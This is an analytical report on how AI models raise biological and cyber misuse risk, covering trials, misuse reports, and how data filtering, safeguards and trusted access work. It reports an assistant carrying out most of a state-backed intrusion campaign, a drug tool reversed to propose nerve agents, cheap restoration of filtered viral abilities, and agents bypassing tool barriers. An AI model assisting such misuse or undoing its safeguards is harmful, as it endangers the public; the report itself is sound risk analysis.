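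Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the measured uplift, as defined earlier, was −1.4 percentage points. AI users succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

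Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and a reduced chance of success, but the estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

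### What nine completions can show

There were only nine completions in total, so two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and had recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to around 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise, from 6.6% to 9.2%.

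The trial's results are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or none, but they are much better evidence against a large one. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 27% of AI users to finish, but about 5% did.

A modest benefit could still matter if many people made the attempt, since a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate means 40% more successes. How far laboratory uplift carries over to real harm is a matter of judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

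The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one workflow. In other ways it probably understates what a determined person could do, because participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine.

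METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI, published one co-author's reflections on the trial. He stresses that it tested only one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Nobody has run a comparable trial on whether AI helps a team of experts develop something new, the task for which biological design tools would be most useful. That trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

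### Novices answering questions on a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published a much more worrying result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as film or English literature, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, and the researchers randomly chose who got AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours, and AI users could consult several models and compare their answers.

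The table gives average scores in per cent for four of the tests. The experts also worked without AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 | not tested |
| Long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 | not tested |

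Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was 4.16 times greater overall, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the increase in accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is roughly a 3.4-fold increase, which is still large. The best models working alone often beat the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not get all the help the models could give.

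The long virology task was the exception. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the AI little to add, because people had to read the right source but not search for it. If so, AI helped novices elsewhere partly by finding or recalling the right information. A model trained on data with that information filtered out could not recall it, although O'Brien and colleagues found that such models can still work from a document that a user supplies. The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to score people on fewer criteria.

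According to participants' notes, most people asked the models to do research or answer questions directly, and they tended to rate explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help. Yet Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting major errors may explain more of the improvement. The share of answers with such corrections was 37 percentage points higher among those written with AI, though only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful help. The laboratory-protocol student's job includes checking plans for mistakes.

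These codes come from automated analysis, and at least one looks unreliable. It recorded an AI refusal for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no AI to refuse them, and for almost the same share in the AI condition. The same doubt applies to the paper's most alarming claim, that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The models and their safeguards also date from mid-2025.

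### Why the bench and the computer gave different answers

The two studies used models of the same generation, so better AI does not explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing them, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. One reason is that a test question needs only one good answer, whereas an experiment fails if any of its steps fails. If AI raised a novice's chance of success on each of five independent steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five would rise only from 3% to 17%.

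Novices also cannot easily tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, a co-author of the laboratory trial, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect, but almost all their participants had very little experience.

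A third explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to move one's hands. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, no text-based product would help a beginner much, and a developer would have less reason to worry about either a student model or an assistant.

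*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues against relying on this barrier. It separates know-how by how long it takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a protocol in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and that these are within reach because many thousands of students and amateurs learn them. Most of those students had teachers, which weakens the comparison with someone working alone. The laboratory trial supports the argument better, since more than half of the people without AI or instruction learned to keep cells growing within eight weeks.

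### Coaching and specialist knowledge

No published trial appears to have given general coaching to one group and specialist knowledge to another. The closest evidence comes from comparing tasks within the laboratory trial. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and people with AI did better at that task. Plasmid assembly required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as people without it.

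Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, and 12 of them went on to make the correct plasmids. That made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments at once and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

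The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, about half of those who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the laboratory. For that task, lack of specialist knowledge seems to have been at least as great an obstacle as lack of laboratory skill.

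This weakens the case for a laboratory-protocol student as a safeguard. Choosing DNA fragments and a way to join them is everyday molecular biology, so the student would still learn to do it if the developer left only dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Customers would expect the student to be good at it. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in sequence analysis and in writing protocols. OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, is the same kind of product. A good specialist model could therefore supply both the coaching that helped in 2025 and the knowledge that was missing.

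Removing pathogen knowledge may still help prevent misuse. The trial's participants worked on a harmless virus, and the researchers gave them the DNA sequences they had to reproduce. Someone with a hazardous aim would also need to know things specific to a dangerous agent, and the trial did not measure how much an AI model helps with that.

### How far the 2025 results still apply

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) suggests that the improvement is incomplete. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, scored 30.6% overall at designing complete procedures for assembling DNA. It failed 14 of the 50 protocol development tasks on all ten attempts. The failed plans usually looked complete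 and well reasoned, and only someone who knew the subject would notice the mistakes. However, the benchmark requires a complete, executable design, and a beginner's project might need less.

In a later trial, the AI developer Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either its own model Beam or the openly available Kimi K3. Evaluators scored the plans on 14 features that a workable plan should contain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam group scored lower and that fewer of its plans earned any points. The trial gives only limited information because the sample was small and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Both models are general assistants, so the trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

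No published trial appears to compare a narrow model with a general one. Cost alone does not explain this, since METR estimates that the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Staff time was the scarcest resource, with four people working on the trial for over a year, and AI companies usually allow only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The comparison would also need many participants, because the difference between two groups that both have AI is likely to be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, which the 2025 trial was too small to detect.

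### What attackers have used assistants for

For computer intrusion, the best public evidence is developers' reports of the misuse they have caught. These reports have no control group, so they cannot measure uplift. They also leave out anyone who escaped detection, and the developer chooses which cases to publish. They are useful for showing which abilities attackers wanted from a model.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers relied mostly on publicly available security-testing tools. The model planned the steps,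 ran those tools, interpreted the results, wrote code and sorted stolen data. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders have little way to check the account.

An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used the same assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for keeping it private. The model helped decide how much to ask for and wrote the demands. The report also described North Korean workers who used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities and then to do the work. They needed help with programming and professional English. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, saying that attackers were mostly adding AI to existing methods to work faster and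 were not gaining new offensive abilities.

Most of these abilities are ordinary ones that any good assistant has. The table sets them against the three example products.

| Ability the attackers used | Translation student | Laboratory-protocol student | Code-security student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in software | No | No | Yes, as its main job |
| Writing and adapting code | No | No | If it also writes repairs |
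| Planning a long series of steps | No | For experiments only | If it works as an agent |
| Running tools and interpreting results | No | No | If it works as an agent |
| Writing convincing professional messages | Partly, from the user's own draft | No | No |
| Sorting stolen documents | Partly, by translating them | No | No |

The translation student would have given GTG-1002 almost nothing and the false job applicants some help with English. How much the code-security student would have helped GTG-1002 depends on its interface. If the product only accepted code and returned a list of suspect lines, the attackers would have had to plan the attack and run the tools themselves, which was most of the work Claude Code saved them. They could still have passed the findings to an openly available model that can plan and run tools. A product that investigates a whole network on its own and tests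 its findings would be more useful to defenders, but it would also have given GTG-1002 most of the help it got from Claude Code.

Anthropic discovered the campaign because the attackers used a service that it monitors. It then closed their accounts and warned the affected organisations. If a code-security student model ran on a customer's own machines, its developer would have no such record of how it was used.

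Reports of attempted biological misuse are much less detailed. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said it had repeatedly shut down misuse of its models, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. That account does not show whether the people involved wanted coaching, specialist knowledge or both.

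## Specialist tools that are hazardous within their own task

Biologists and chemists already work with AI models much narrower than a student model for laboratory protocols or code security would be. A biological design tool predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological sequences, and most cannot draft a letter or hold a conversation. Biosecurity researchers worry about these tools despite their narrowness. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" and warn that people could misuse them at several steps in developing a biological weapon.

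### More people, or worse harm

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that language models and biological design tools create different dangers. Language models increase the number of people who could cause harm, because they explain existing knowledge, give step-by-step instructions and help when experiments fail. Biological design tools may increase the worst harm a skilled person could do. They might help them design a pathogen worse than any found in nature, or a weapon predictable enough for a state to want.

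Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried and failed to make biological weapons, although its lead researcher was a trained virologist. Sandbrink thinks one of these failures was probably due to missing practical know-how, which an AI laboratory assistant might have supplied. A design tool would probably not have helped the cult, which could not yet handle existing agents. The United States had the necessary skills in the 1960s but left its biological weapons out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. A programme like that would need little coaching, but it might want a tool that made the weapon easier to control.

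Sandbrink expects access controls to work fairly well for language models, because only a few companies can build the best ones and the people who gain most from them often lack the skill to get around the controls. But skilled people who want to misuse a design tool may have legitimate access to it through their work, or be able to build their own. He therefore puts more weight on intelligence work, norms against biological weapons, and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

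Replacing a general assistant with narrow students could reduce the first danger, as long as none of the students is a good laboratory coach. It would not reduce the second if one of the students designed proteins or genomes. Developers train most design tools on biological data rather than distilling them from a language model, but the customers of a company selling specialist models to biotechnology firms would soon want a design tool.

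The danger from design tools is less well established than the danger from coaching. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and judged the tools of the time too brittle to pose an immediate risk. They noted that even AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learns patterns but captures almost none of the underlying physics and chemistry. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed worrying abilities that such models might acquire and found that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one, which concerned how viruses escape immunity. Progress since then seems to have been steady. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), experts described the period it covered as one of refinement without fundamental shifts, and biological models still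 performed poorly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses.

None of this evidence suggests that narrowness makes these tools safe. Peppin and colleagues, although sceptical, recommend focusing on models built for biology rather than on general models as a class. NTI reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. Specialising a model in these fields tends to make it better at its task, and the task is the source of the hazard.

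### General agents that operate specialist tools

Until recently, design tools were hard for beginners to use because they had to choose the right tool, prepare its input, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass the results to the next tool. Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that language models would remove much of this difficulty, so that people with fewer skills could also reach the higher level of capability these tools offer.

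Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites a June 2026 evaluation by the research organisation RAND, in which agents built on language models could already do the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools. The Forum expects agents to coordinate many tools across a whole project soon. It also expects that non-experts may use agents to build new biological tools for narrow tasks, so withholding a specialist tool may not prevent people from gaining its abilities.

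In the earlier model of misuse, design tools were hard to use, which kept $p$, the chance that hazardous help gets through, low for beginners even when a tool had no safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a beginner could get useful work out of a tool 2% of the time alone and 50% of the time with an agent. The tool's expected gain to the beginner would then be 25 times as large, with no change to the tool. An expert who could already operate it would mainly save time.

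Developers could build barriers into the tools to stop agents from misusing them. The Forum doubts that such barriers would be enough, citing experiments that suggest agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends spreading the protections across the general model, the software that runs the agent, the biological tool and the computers that host it, with logging and human review for the riskiest work. Monitoring also has to change, because the warning signs may be spread over many tool calls and pieces of code, and a filter that reads one answer at a time could miss them.

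A company that sold only a protein-design student could not assume that beginners would be unable to use it, because a general agent from another company could operate it for them. If that agent were a well-guarded assistant, its refusals and monitoring would provide some protection against misuse of the design tool. An agent built on an open-weight model would probably provide much less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of a set of prompts about dangerous biological topics. It also estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability.

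### A drug-discovery tool with its scoring reversed

The clearest example of a tool that is hazardous within its own task comes from chemistry. Drug companies use generative models to propose new molecules and other models to predict which would be toxic. The toxicity score normally counts against a molecule, so the search moves towards compounds that might be safe as medicines.

In an exercise that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, a drug-discovery team reversed this scoring to favour molecules predicted to be toxic. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that it predicted would be equally toxic.

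The knowledge that protected patients therefore also made the system hazardous, because a model that can recognise toxic molecules to avoid them can also be used to find them. Removing the toxicity predictor would defeat the purpose of the product, since the company would be more likely to pursue poisonous drug candidates. Limiting the system to molecule search would not help either, because a search for toxic molecules is still within that scope.

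Refusal training is also hard to apply to a molecule generator. A general assistant can often infer a user's aim from a written request, but a molecule generator receives its goal as numbers, which reveal little about that aim. To prevent this misuse, a developer would have to control which goals customers could set or check who the customers were. It could do both if it ran the model on its own servers, but a customer who had the model's weights and code could change the goal freely.

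The exercise is weaker evidence about uplift. Its results were predictions, and Pannu and colleagues describe the work on more toxic molecules as computational. An attacker would still have to make the compound. Known nerve agents are already in the scientific literature, so an attacker's chance of success without the tool, $B$, may depend more on materials and skill than on ideas. Sandbrink writes that AI can raise the worst harm from chemical weapons only so far, because a chemical does not spread from person to person as a virus does.

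The lesson also applies to some students distilled from language models. A laboratory-protocol student can warn users about dangerous combinations of materials only if it has learned which ones are dangerous. Its developer could make it describe these hazards in general terms, but a student that had learned nothing about them would give worse safety advice.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

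Some developers of biological models have tried to keep the useful abilities and remove the worst ones by filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with language models. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins and hardly affected its work on other proteins.

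To test whether such exclusions last, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions trained their own protein models for that paper. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family, and ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from all the available proteins, and others from data with viral proteins removed. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people.

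The researchers then tested the models on filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering out viral proteins worked better as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins, where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose by 0.196. The filtered models' rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

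The filter's effect varied by virus family. In the largest model, most of the loss on mutations came from retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. A developer that measured only the average could overestimate what its filter had removed.

Further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. On the same assumptions, restoring the 650-million-parameter model would cost about $15. The researchers suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but even ten times the highest figure would be less than $800. They also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, given suitable training material.

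These figures leave out the work of finding the right data. The researchers consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. They measured performance on viral proteins, which they do not equate with the ability to cause harm, and trained each model only once. Restoring the viral ability also made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but the loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

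More encouragingly for developers, when the researchers removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the model lost ability mostly on those groups. Protein models seem to need data on a family of viruses to become good at it, and do not easily generalize from other families. Controlling access to new and sensitive datasets might therefore be more useful than filtering out data that anyone can download. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

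There is less evidence for genome models. Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, and this improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they could not measure how much the exclusion had achieved, because they had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a broader test of Evo 2, including predictions read from the model's internal activity as well as its output. The internal activity matters because a filtered model, like a narrow student with residual capability, might contain information that its ordinary output does not reveal.

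In 2025, researchers used genome language models to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that the work produced 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses they were based on. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and Evo 2's filter was not meant to exclude them. Doctors may be able to use them against antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

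The bacteriophages show that such models can help write a complete, working viral genome, which weakens any argument that designing a working virus is beyond them altogether. They do not show that a model could do the same for a human virus missing from its training data, and the results on protein families are a reason to doubt it. The safety of a filtered genome model then depends on how hard it is to supply the missing data, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that general agents may help people restore abilities that developers filtered out.

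### How many tools carry safeguards

Most biological tools have no safeguards to undo. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the largest survey to count safeguards in such tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, searched academic databases for papers on biological models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. Language models screened the papers and extracted details of each model, such as training data and safeguards. The final database held 1,196 models, and researchers reviewed the 72 most notable by hand.

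| Epoch AI's finding | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leading general language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Code for running the model publicly available | 58% |
| Training data shared | 46% |
| Weights publicly available | 23% |
| Available only through a controlled interface | 3.8% |

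Going by the percentages, only about 17 of the specialist models had a safeguard. About 11 of these had safety training after pretraining, six had filtered training data, and one had a run-time filter on requests or outputs. Some had more than one of these safeguards. General assistants rely heavily on run-time filters.

The count of safeguards may be slightly too low. Epoch AI's staff checked every model that the automated process had marked as having a safeguard, which removes false positives, but the count may still omit safeguards that the process overlooked. Even if the true share of specialist models with safeguards were three times as high, more than 95% would still have none documented. The survey did not judge whether the safeguards worked.

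RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of the tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. The other 29, about half, fell into neither category. The share of hazardous tools among all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database could be much lower, because the index covered only state-of-the-art tools.

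Deciding which tools need control is difficult. Moulange and colleagues point out that experts disagree about which properties make a design tool dangerous. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing tools for abilities, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, instead of relying on lists of dangerous organisms. A list draws a clear line, but it cannot cover an organism that nobody has designed yet. Pannu and colleagues would start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because the harm from a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen is more limited.

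A biological model's size is a poor guide to its risk. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, cost about $10,000 and took at most $3.7 \times 10^{20}$ computing operations. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million to train. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report biological models only above $10^{23}$ operations, about 270 times as many as RoseTTAFold used. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computing power predicts the risk of biological tools as well as it does for chatbots, and Epoch AI thinks that biological models are limited more by data than by computing power.

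Specialist tools also spread when others adapt them. Of the models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of those are built on ESM-2. Once a base model is public, each laboratory that adapts it decides for itself what safeguards to add, if any.

### Finding a flaw in order to fix it

Computer security raises the same problem. Defenders and intruders both read a program's code, pick out places where it might go wrong, work out whether an outsider could reach them, and confirm that the flaw is real. Their work diverges only when the defender writes a repair and the intruder writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

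Even the final steps of defense and attack overlap. Software maintainers receive many false alarms, so they often want proof that a reported flaw is real, and a convincing proof can be a large part of an exploit. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was before all users have installed it. A developer cannot make a code-security student model better at finding flaws for defenders without also making it more useful to attackers.

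The developer could still leave out the last step, so that the student finds and repairs flaws but does not write exploits. This would make an unskilled intruder's job harder, although a skilled one could write the exploit. The developer could also have the student analyse only code that the customer can prove it owns. That would protect private software but not free software, whose code anyone can read and on which companies build many of their products.

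Whether such a student does more good than harm depends partly on who uses it first. Suppose that a program has 20 serious flaws and that the student finds each one with a probability of 90% every time someone runs it. An intruder who ran it on an unchecked program would almost certainly find something. If the defender had run it once and repaired everything it found, an intruder's independent run would find a remaining flaw with a probability of:

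$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.9)^{20} \approx 0.85$$

If the defender ran it three times, the probability would fall to about 2%. The numbers are invented, and repeated runs would probably miss some of the same flaws, which would make them less useful to the defender. But an intruder using the same student model would miss those flaws too. The defender's advantage disappears if nobody installs the repairs.

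This argument is much weaker in biology. Software companies can release a fix within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best, and people have to be persuaded to take it. A widely available tool for finding software flaws could therefore make software safer over time if defenders use it early and often. That is a reason to give defenders a head start, as some developers did in 2026 by restricting their strongest cyber models to vetted users. A widely available tool for designing pathogens offers no comparable benefit.

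### Sorting tasks by their distance from a hazard

Narrow tools range from harmless to very dangerous, so a developer needs a way to sort tasks by risk before deciding whether narrowing is enough. A useful test is to check how the student's hazardous ability changes as the student gets better at its task.

| Group | Examples | Effect of making the student better at its job | What narrowing achieves |
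|---|---|---|---|
| Far from any hazard | Translation, reading invoices | Hazardous ability hardly changes | Most of the protection, if the student has little residual capability |
| Adjacent to a hazard | Laboratory troubleshooting, general coding | Hazardous ability rises to some extent | Removes specific dangerous knowledge but leaves general skill |
| Hazardous at the core | Pathogen design, exploit development | Hazardous ability rises about as fast | Little or nothing |

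An invoice reader has to recognise dates, amounts and supplier names. A developer could improve it for years without teaching it anything useful to a weapons project, and a customer would not notice if it knew no biology. Translation is similar. The main danger with these tools is residual capability, so the developer has to test for it.

Laboratory troubleshooting is adjacent because the skill is general while the worst hazards are specific. A student that can explain why a cell culture died would probably help with other cultures too, even if its training left out dangerous pathogens. General coding belongs here for the same reason, since a model that could not write scripts or handle data would be useless to customers as well as attackers.

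For AI laboratory assistants, Sandbrink proposes checks much like Wybitul's. Users would have to prove their identity and document a biosafety and biosecurity review before getting help with controlled agents. He thinks general models offered to the public do not need to be able to give instructions for dual-use experiments.

Pathogen design and exploit development are themselves hazardous, so a student that could do only one of them would still help an attacker more as it improved. In principle, a developer could look for a safer, related task, such as designing industrial enzymes, but it would have to test whether the resulting student lacked the hazardous ability.

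A task can move from one group to another. Drug discovery seems unrelated to weapons, but someone can reverse a tool's scoring so that it rewards toxicity. General coding moves closer to the hazardous group as models become able to find serious flaws by themselves, since writing good software and finding mistakes in it take the same ability. Even within biological design, the Global Risk Index found as many tools of little concern as tools that needed attention. A developer should therefore sort each product by its measured abilities, and do so again when the product improves or gains access to other tools.

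Developers who keep a hazardous specialist available have to decide who may use it. This is harder for biological tools than for assistants because universities make most of them, and academic groups seldom have the money to run a controlled service indefinitely. Sandbrink suggests a publicly maintained platform that would check users' credentials for developers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) has since proposed a way to control access, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that very few developers offer managed access.

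## Specialists in actual release: the trusted-access programmes of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began reserving some of their models' most hazardous abilities for vetted customers. OpenAI sold several of the resulting products as specialists in biology or computer security. Most of these are the company's general model with fewer refusals and a restricted customer list, sometimes with extra training in the specialist field. A customer might mistake them for narrow models of the kind Drexler imagined.

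### Rules on the service instead of limits on the model

Shevlane's structured access is meant to stop people from using a model harmfully and from getting around the rules by altering or copying it. To prevent this, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It can tighten a rule for one customer or for everyone without retraining the model, and cut off customers who break the rules.

In a trusted-access programme, an applicant identifies itself and explains what it wants the model for. The developer reviews the application, sets conditions such as limiting the model to named staff, and monitors how the customer uses it. The model can keep every hazardous ability, so the protection depends on how well the developer knows its customers. A developer that has actually left the hazardous ability out of a narrow student does not need to know who is using it.

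Copying is a greater danger to the trusted-access design than to a translation student, because a thief who copied the translation student would only get a translator. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models. A student distilled from a model for vetted security researchers could have many of the same abilities, and its new owner would have no reason to vet anyone.

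### A biology specialist made from the flagship

In June 2026, OpenAI replaced its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the new model by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on life-sciences data. OpenAI describes the new model as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology. A drug company that bought access therefore also got a general assistant, and OpenAI advertised the model as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger drug-discovery skills.

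The extra training made a moderate difference. On an OpenAI test of predicting how changes to a real laboratory procedure would affect the outcome, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats, and the model did worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. This is very weak narrowing, since further training on other subjects gives no reason to think that the model lost GPT-5.5's knowledge of viruses. OpenAI still treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

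The specialist differs most from the general model in what it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also lacks the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's widely available flagships. Classifiers still help staff find suspicious activity, which they act on afterwards.

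The company calls trusted access the primary safeguard. It checks that an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who logs in. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Approved customers must follow least privilege in deciding which employees get access. Rauba and colleagues want developers to apply the same principle to a model's abilities, but here it applies only to people, and every approved user gets the whole model.

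OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for US government partners and vetted developers. OpenAI's reason is that the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats, and that advanced AI should give them a meaningful advantage. A narrow student without knowledge of dangerous pathogens would be of little use to someone developing a vaccine against one.

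### The same weights with a different boundary

The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, is even less of a separate specialist. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or new fine-tuning. OpenAI changed which questions it answers and who may ask them.

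On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 1.8% |

With refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the questions right and Astra got 63.3%. Refusals can account for the whole gap, without any difference in knowledge. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra, which is what one would expect from two products with identical weights. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts and the refusal rate may not cover exactly the same answers.

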